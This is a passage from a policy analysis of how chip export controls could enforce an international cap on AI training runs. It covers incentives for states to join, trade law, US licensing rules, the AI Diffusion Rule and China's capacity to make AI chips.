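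He also points out that a ban must apply to members that break the rules, or states could join to avoid it. Iraq's purchases as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty show this danger. A state could likewise join a training-run agreement to get chips and then use them for a secret run, so inspections inside member states matter as much as the export ban.

### From the number of members to the share of supply

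Counting members makes sense for a good that many countries make and buy. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the refrigerant market left to non-members shrank as more countries joined the Montreal Protocol. AI chips are different because so few countries can make them. A handful of members with the right companies could withhold nearly all of the supply, and members without a chip industry would have none to withhold.

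The model therefore needs the members' share of chip supply, s, in place of their number. Let V be the value to a state of all the AI chips it would like to import, and c the cost of joining. An outsider can replace some fraction a of what it loses by buying from a supplier that is not a member. Joining pays when

s × V × (1 − a) > c

Take V = 10 and keep the cost of joining at 3:

| Members' share of supply | Fraction of the loss replaced elsewhere | Value lost by staying out | Net gain from joining |
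|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 2 | −1 |
| 90% | None | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | One half | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | Two-thirds | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | Four-fifths | 1.8 | −1.2 |

In this example, an alternative supplier that can replace two-thirds of the loss removes the whole incentive, even though the members make 90% of the world's chips when the ban begins. The supplier's chips need not be as good as the members' chips. Replacing the loss may also be easier than the table suggests, because a country puts its first chips to their most valuable uses, so half the chips may bring well over half the value. China is the obvious candidate if it stays outside. Other ways around the ban also raise a, including smuggling and renting chips in members' data centres. The MIRI draft would allow such renting by default.

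A new member that makes a third of the world's AI chips would sharply increase the pressure on countries still outside the agreement, while a twentieth chip importer would barely change it. A training-run agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's condition for entry into force, but require members to account for at least two-thirds of world chip production instead of two-thirds of CFC consumption.

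States also differ greatly in how much they lose by joining. A country that wants chips for hospitals, banks and ordinary software gives up little under a cap on training, because the cap leaves those uses alone. Its loss may be well below 3. A government determined to train a model above the cap might put its loss at 12. With V = 10 it would never join, even if the members controlled the entire supply of chips. The incentive works best on the countries that were least likely to break the limit, and the ban can only slow the others down, as CoCom did.

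### Did the trade rules bring countries in?

Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew fast after it took effect, and Barrett lists several reasons to join besides the trade restrictions. Countries could replace ozone-depleting chemicals at modest cost, and continuing to use them would have done great damage, above all through deaths from skin cancer. The companies that made these chemicals were also the best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. Developing countries had looser limits at first, and a Multilateral Fund paid their costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007.

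The timing does not show which of these mattered most. China and India held out at first, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members had agreed in 1990 to set up the fund, which suggests that the money mattered. But at the same meeting they also tightened the ban on exports to non-members, so the reward for joining and the penalty for staying out grew at the same time. Barrett says that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. If he is right, the ban worked without leaving much evidence, which makes it hard to distinguish from a ban that made no difference.

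Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate how one country's decision affected the next. Barrett and Dannenberg report that he found early ratifications led other countries to follow because of the trade restriction, as the model predicts. This is better evidence than the growth in membership alone, but it depends on the model describing reasonably well how governments decide.

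*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 and distinguishes 28 types of clause that restrict trade. Treaties with more such restrictions gained more members after taking effect. This is a correlation, and negotiators may put trade restrictions into treaties they already expect to grow. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Beron and colleagues dispute whether the Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it more attractive.

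Its most convincing example is a smaller one, the convention that manages Atlantic tuna, whose members restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in certain non-member countries. The ship owners pressed their governments to act, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing rules and joined. The trade restrictions are hard to dismiss as a cause, because the owners who lost money were the ones who asked their governments to join. But these countries were small, depended on selling to the members and gave up little of national importance.

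*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) simulated the threat of an embargo on countries that stay out of a climate agreement. The threat could bring every country in, have no effect or make cooperation worse, depending on how much the countries differed in their demand for fuel and the climate damage they expected.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members probably helped, together with money from the treaty's fund and cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. But a country that wants a frontier model has no cheap substitute for a large training run. Members of a training-run agreement could still offer an equivalent of the fund, such as subsidised chips for permitted uses or access to their existing models, and the Montreal precedent is a good reason to do so alongside a ban on chip exports to non-members.

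### Trade law

A ban on selling chips to non-members of the AI agreement would conflict, on its face, with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI of the GATT forbids most export bans, and Article I forbids a WTO member to favour one member's trade over another's. Defenders of the ban would have to rely on an exception.

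Article XXI, the security exception, lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations. One of these explicitly covers nuclear material. No clause names chips, so a government restricting them would have to argue that the trade supplies a foreign military, at least indirectly, or that it is acting during a war "or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that judges can check whether such an emergency exists, though states have wide freedom to choose their response. The United States maintains that each state may judge this for itself. WTO panels rejected that position in 2022, in cases about US steel and aluminium tariffs.

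A ban on sales to China would fit the exception more easily than a ban on sales to a friendly country that had merely declined to sign. To justify the second ban, governments might invoke Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human life if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Barrett and Dannenberg note that past rulings suggest the WTO would view joint action more favorably than action by one country alone. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's, which exempts non-members that comply, would make it harder to argue that the ban discriminates arbitrarily.

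In practice, trade law is unlikely to stop a determined coalition. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The WTO's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a state that loses can block the ruling by appealing. A ban agreed by the United States and China would have a clearer legal basis if the UN Security Council ordered it, because Article XXI also protects measures that carry out obligations under the UN Charter for peace and security. Both countries hold permanent seats on the Council, so it could order the ban if the other three permanent members did not veto it and enough elected members agreed.

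### How chips differ from nuclear material

The drafts borrow most heavily from the nuclear precedent, but chip production is more concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore withhold chips more completely than the nuclear suppliers ever withheld centrifuge parts.

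That refusal would cost suppliers far more revenue with AI chips, because a large part of the economy uses them, while few companies need enriched uranium. Big customers would also press for exceptions, as India did. The same demand makes V large in the model, which strengthens the incentive to join. Promises about use also give less assurance, because phosgene that goes into plastics can't be used for anything else, whereas a data centre can run permitted services by day and a banned training run by night on the same machines.

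Controls on AI chips have an advantage over controls on plutonium because chips wear out much sooner. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen batch remains a danger more or less forever. A non-member without its own chip factories would have to keep evading the controls to replace its chips, so a ban that let some through in its first year could still work in its fifth.

Chips are much harder to find than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that detectors at ports can sometimes pick up and that inspectors can use to measure what is in a container. The IAEA designs its checks around quantities as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A chip emits nothing that sets it apart from other electronics, so inspectors must rely on serial numbers, sales records and the electricity that a working data centre consumes. The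 thousand H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days fit into 125 ordinary servers, which customs officers could not distinguish from other computers with a radiation detector.

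## How a chip export licence works, and which states must apply it

Customs officers can't pick out AI chips at a port, so export controls put most of the work on the exporter. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter must establish what the goods are, where they are going, who will receive them and how the buyer will use them. The United States has the most detailed such system for chips, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

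### One shipment through the American system

Suppose an American company wants to send 125 servers, containing a thousand H100s in total, to a data centre in Egypt. It first classifies the goods by finding their entry on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers fast processors, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a buyer can't avoid the control by ordering the chips inside a server.

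Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the destination. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the United States required a licence to export these goods to about 40 countries before November 2026, and then added five more. Egypt joined the list in October 2023. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries. France is not on the list, so a French company in Paris could normally buy the same servers without a licence.

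The exporter then looks at the end user. It needs a licence for any destination if the buyer, or the company that ultimately owns it, has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same servers would need a licence to go to a Chinese company's data centre in Paris. The exporter also checks the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy.

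Some end uses require a licence too, including weapons programmes, Chinese supercomputers and, since November 2026, data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters are responsible for what they had reason to know as well as what the buyer told them. BIS publishes warning signs that should prompt exporters to ask more questions.

The Egyptian order needs a licence because of its destination, so the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for countries such as Egypt and a presumption of denial for embargoed countries and their companies. In January 2026 the United States moved some chips bound for China to case-by-case review, which carries no presumption of approval or denial.

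BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and the January rule (Federal Register, 2026) has an unusually long list of them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The total computing power of each product sold to China must not exceed half of what the company has sold in the United States. A training-run agreement could reuse the first three conditions. The fourth would help little, because a limit tied to American sales rises as those sales grow.

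The servers remain subject to American export controls after the licence is granted. If the Egyptian data centre later sold them to a company in Sudan, or to another company in Cairo, it would need permission from BIS again. American officials can't seize servers in Cairo, but they can fine the seller or cut it off from American goods.

### Speed limits and the chips that slip under them

Entry 3A090 sorts chips mainly by TPP, which is speed multiplied by bit length. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts.

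The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence for a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The speed requirement made some sense, because a large training run divides the work among many chips that constantly exchange results. But Nvidia easily avoided it by reducing the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s. The company left the processors almost unchanged and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

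| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Licence for China under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

BIS later judged that the chips, despite their slower links, had "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, the model that briefly shook American stock markets in January 2025.

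In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Sellers of some weaker data-centre chips could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer.

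The density test stops designers from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a fast chip into smaller ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. Two half-sized versions would each have a TPP of only 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire them together. But each would still have a density of 6.04 and so would need a licence.

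Nvidia responded with the H20, a large chip with a slow processor. For designs of that density, the rule's band of weaker chips began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20, at 2,368, fell just below it. The chip kept the fast links and fast memory that make it good at running finished models, and Nvidia sold it freely in China until the US government imposed a licence requirement in 2025. When a speed limit is published, designers will usually reduce whatever the rule measures and keep the rest of the chip's performance.

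This matters more for a training-run agreement than for a policy of staying ahead of China. By TPP, 6.7 H20s equal one H100. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so a thousand H20s could do it in about 78 days on the same assumptions. Those H20s would need more than 21 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A strict cap would therefore require members to limit each buyer's total computing power and count slower chips towards that limit. This makes the MIRI draft's very broad category of advanced chips look less excessive.

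### American rules for chips made elsewhere

The servers bound for Egypt might never enter the United States. TSMC makes the H100's processor in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company could assemble the server there and ship it straight to Cairo. An ordinary export law covers only goods that leave the country that passed it. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to extend its law to many other shipments.

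The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers the item if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is a product of American technology. Chip designers rely on American software and chip factories rely on American machines, so few advanced chips fail both tests. The item need not contain American parts or pass through the United States, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out.

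Once the rule applies, the foreign seller must go through the same steps as an American exporter. The Taiwanese company would need a BIS licence for Egypt but normally not for France. Foreign companies mostly comply because they need their American suppliers and could lose them by refusing. In 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

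In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, and it counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip. The expanded rule also applied to South Korean memory makers, though they might be exempted if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. The rule therefore works partly as a threat, because an ally must either write its own controls or have Washington's applied to its companies.

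The rule could fill a gap in a training-run agreement if an important supplier state refused to join. It would do little against a factory that used no American technology, which China is trying to build, and each extension of the rule gives foreign companies another reason to replace their American tools. The rule would also be awkward in an agreement among equals, because a Dutch or Korean government that had accepted a common cap might reasonably expect to enforce the cap under its own law.

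### The powers of other supplier states

CSIS compared the American system with the laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. Its findings describe the law in early 2025.

| Legal power | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods that no multilateral regime lists | Yes | Generally yes | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Yes, through the Entity List | None in the EU except through sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Yes |
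| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Weapons and advanced chipmaking | Weapons and military uses, possibly more in the EU | Any use likely to endanger national security or interests |
| Control advanced chips to the whole of China | Yes | No, except partly in Taiwan | Does not apply |
| Control foreign-made goods | Yes | No meaningful equivalent | Yes |

The first row matters most because refusing to export a listed chip is the basic task under any agreement. The Netherlands and Japan have both added goods to their control lists without waiting for an international regime. In 2023 the Dutch government placed export controls on chipmaking equipment under an EU regulation that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for "reasons of public security". Japan controlled 23 types of equipment under its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

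The weaker legal powers lower down the table could still undermine a ban. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies legally avoided the rule by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Japan could not control goods that its companies made abroad. A chip company in a member state could likewise move its final assembly to a non-member and ship from there, unless the agreement also controlled the parts.

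CSIS thinks allies' laws are only part of the problem, so it recommends work on their enforcement capacity and willingness as well. The Netherlands and Japan announced their equipment controls in March 2023 using powers they already had, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were worth $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Japan also chose not to apply a presumption of denial.

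A government's willingness to restrict Chinese companies can change quickly. When CSIS wrote, no US ally had followed the United States in publicly restricting named Chinese AI and chip companies. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own list of restricted companies.

China has passed at least five economic-security laws since 2020, and its newest export rules copy several American tools. The two leading members of a US–China agreement would therefore have strong legal powers to enforce it, while the states that make most of the chips and chipmaking machines would have weaker ones. Those states would need new legislation, which the agreement could require as a condition of entry.

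### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest anyone has come to a worldwide system for rationing chips is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence for AI chips going to any country, and then relaxed that requirement according to the country's group. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) describe three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
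|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom | No national limit, after the buyer signs a certificate |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil | Limited quantities, with more for approved data centres |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries | Presumption of denial |

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let a single buyer import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each year without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit was equivalent to 1,700 H100s. Larger orders counted against a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could roughly double its cap by signing an agreement with the US government on security and export controls.

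Companies that wanted more could apply for approved status, which required them to protect their buildings and networks to a high standard and report to BIS on the chips they held. Approved companies from the top tier could build data centres across most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier.

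The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished parameters of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Buyers in the top tier had to promise to get BIS's permission before renting chips to outside companies to train such models. These provisions are the closest American law has come to limiting other countries' training runs, and they used the same measure as the draft treaties.

But the rule allowed too many chips to enforce a fixed limit on training runs. On the assumptions behind the earlier estimates, a buyer with 1,700 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a week, though 10^26 FLOP would take almost two years. A government that pooled its national allowance of 50,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. The quotas could have kept most countries well behind American companies, which was their aim. Enforcing an agreement with a fixed limit would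 require much smaller quotas or inspectors in the data centres.

Allies and the American AI industry both objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the second tier, even though the EU is a single market. After the change of administration, BIS itself called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

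The complaint about second-class status would be weaker against a scheme based on membership. The Diffusion Rule set no conditions under which Poland could move into the top tier, whereas a state outside a training-run agreement could get full access by joining. The complaint about complexity would remain, because any system that rations chips by country has to count the chips, trace who owns each buyer and decide how to treat companies that operate in several countries.

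Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded the rule, including its national caps and its control on model parameters, and confirmed that it "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies to shipments to any country, as the Diffusion Rule had provided. Nobody knows how well the tiers and caps would have worked, or how many countries would have accepted US terms for raising their limits.

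In 2025 the law firm O'Melveny expected country-by-country negotiations to replace the caps. Such negotiations give each large customer a reason to hold out for a better deal than others got. A treaty could avoid this by applying the same rule to every non-member.

### Turning national licences into a treaty system

The American licensing procedure could stay largely the same under a training-run agreement. An exporter would still classify the goods, check the buyer and apply for a licence, but the reasons for refusing one would have to change. The current rules depend on whether a country is under an American arms embargo, and one of their stated goals is to preserve American technological leadership. Under an agreement, officials would check whether the buyer and its parent company were from member states, so a friendly country that did not join would lose the easy access to chips it has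 now.

American law already allows export controls that fulfil the country's declared international obligations, so Congress might not need to add a new ground for refusing a licence. A European government might have more difficulty, because it would have to argue that selling chips to a peaceful non-member endangered public security, and the buyer could challenge that in court.

Members would also need one list of controlled goods. Russia could block changes to such a list in the obvious forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it is a member and every change requires consensus. The Arrangement's founding document also commits members not to direct it against any state or group of states. Some members have begun to agree controls outside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to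 the American list to match partner countries' controls, and allowed those items to be exported without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. This is a workable model for a shared chip list if the countries that matter choose to copy it.

Even with a common list, each government would see only its own exports. Suppose three members each allow a buyer 1,700 H100s a year. A buyer that orders from all three gets 5,100, and no single government sees the total. The MIRI draft solves this by sending every transfer to one technical body. A lighter version would leave licensing to national governments but make them record each sale in a common register like Belfield's. Members could also promise to consult any member that had refused an order before approving it themselves, as the nuclear suppliers already do for dual-use goods.

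The hardest part may be updating the technical limits that determine which chips are controlled. CSIS says a new item can take up to three years to reach the Wassenaar list, even when conditions are favourable. BIS, acting alone, took one year to close the A800 loophole, and Nvidia soon had a new chip just below the revised limits. A council in which the United States and China each had a veto could easily be slower than BIS.

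The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by letting its members tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without ratifying a new amendment. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote with enough support from both developing and industrialised countries, and it binds all members after six months. A chip agreement could use the same procedure for its speed and quantity thresholds, and keep unanimity for bigger changes such as raising the cap.

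Those thresholds would also need to move differently from American ones. A country that wants to stay ahead can relax its limits as its own chips improve. The United States set its threshold at a TPP of 4,800 in 2022, and in January 2026 it extended case-by-case review for exports to China to chips with a TPP of up to 21,000. Members enforcing a fixed cap on training runs could not relax their limits in this way, because old chips can still be used to exceed the cap.

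## Chipmaking outside the agreement

Export controls don't limit the chips that a non-member makes for itself. China already makes AI chips, though they are slower than Nvidia's and it makes far fewer of them. No other country outside the main suppliers comes close to China's chipmaking ability, so the size of this gap in the controls depends mostly on whether China joins the agreement.

### From design to server

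A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch the pattern and deposit thin layers of material, and the cycle repeats many times. The factory cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies. Memory makers stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant mounts the processor die and the HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and an assembler installs the finished chips in servers.

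| Step | Leading suppliers outside China | Chinese suppliers | Time for a newcomer to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Four American companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon and others | A few years, longer for the software |
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML (Netherlands) | None | More than ten years |
| Older lithography machines for advanced chips | Two: ASML and Nikon (Japan) | None proven in volume production | About ten years |
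| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Four: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Several, some near the frontier | Five to ten years |
| Fabrication of the processor | Three: TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) | SMIC | More than ten years |
| HBM | Three: SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC, starting production | Five to ten years |
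| Packaging | Three: TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | Two to five years |
| Server assembly | About half a dozen, mostly Taiwanese, with plants in several countries | Many | One or two years |

The times are rough guesses for a country with money and engineers but no chip industry, and they assume that no member helps it.

Even where several companies share a step, one often dominates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Nvidia would produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and use 52% of the world's HBM. According to Epoch AI, Google's main chip partner, Broadcom, shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in one recent quarter.

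Lithography is the hardest step to replace. EUV machines can print very fine patterns in one pass. Without them, a factory must print the same pattern in several passes with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which is slower and more prone to error. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own until after 2030. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with foreign DUV machines. In April 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* found no confirmation that any factory was using the nearest Chinese alternative in production.

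A chipmaker that buys the machines still needs years of practice to run them well. SMIC started in 2000 and took about two decades to reach 7-nanometre chips, even with imported equipment. Packaging is easier. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and US export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding one die on top of another.

### Huawei's output in H100-equivalents

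Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI converts these into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds. The new Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each Ascend 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no built-in 8-bit arithmetic, so the comparison uses 16-bit operations. The 910C performs about 780 trillion of these per second and the H100 performs 989 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100.

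| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches 6%.

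Some of the table's figures are much more certain than others. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and it calls the result highly speculative. The figure for Chinese-made HBM is also uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If none of that HBM were made in China and Huawei had no other source, the total would fall to about 760,000.

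Peak speed also overstates how well these chips perform. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% by peak speed. The 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Huawei designed it for a stage of inference that needs less bandwidth, so it is poorly suited to training. Excluding the 950PR, Huawei's output for the year is about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

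China also has other chip designers besides Huawei. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, although according to Tom's Hardware it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. China also has chips from earlier years and from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet.

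### Memory, yields and stockpiles

SMIC makes the 950PR's processors with a 7-nanometre-class process that fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process that fits about 224 million. SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, which gives no percentage.

The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls quickly as they get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. If defects are spread evenly, the yield for a die of area A is

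yield = 0.7^(A / 137)

A 665-square-millimetre die, the size in the 910C, would then have a yield of about 18%, and a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in the 950, would have a yield of about 35%. This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its newer chip, even though they hold fewer circuits. The 70% is only an assumption, so these are not estimates of SMIC's real yields.

HBM is probably a tighter limit than SMIC's factories, however. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It estimates that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000, but even at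 that level HBM looks scarcer than processors.

Chinese companies prepared for the shortage by buying about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, which would leave Huawei with Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to grow from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

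The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China. In *Escape Velocity*, it expects Chinese companies to catch up in AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and in the newest generation of HBM in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Chinese companies have stockpiled chipmaking machines as well as memory. They rushed to buy the machines before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023, and some signs suggest they have bought heavily since. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and the buyers may be using the machines in new factories rather than stockpiling them.

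Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. One Nvidia B300 has 6.75 times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the ratio between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027. Huawei plans systems that link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But distant chips in these systems share connections that can become congested, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

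Later attempts may have gone better. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

### If China is a member

If the US, China and the other main suppliers joined an agreement, non-members would have almost no way to make advanced AI chips, because they would lack lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and factories capable of making modern processors. Even a rich country would probably need more than a decade to build the whole supply chain, and its neighbours would see the factories being built.

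China would have to control its exports as strictly as the United States does, or a non-member would turn to Huawei for chips or to Chinese toolmakers for etching and deposition machines. The MIRI draft's stricter rule for chipmaking equipment would cover both countries' toolmakers.

Existing chips would be a more immediate problem than new factories. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% or so has gone to other countries. Many of them would probably join the agreement, but any that didn't would keep the chips they had.

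Old factories could also matter under a strict cap. Google's first AI chip, made in 2015 with 28-nanometre technology, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 1/22 of an H100's speed. It could run models but not train them, so a non-member would need a more capable design. If a 28-nanometre training chip could match that speed, about 22,000 of them would equal the peak speed of a thousand H100s, more than enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Slow memory and links would lengthen the run, perhaps by a lot, but 22,000 chips is a small order for a working factory. This is a good reason for the MIRI draft to control chips and equipment down to the 28-nanometre level. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, old factories would matter much less.

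### If China stays outside

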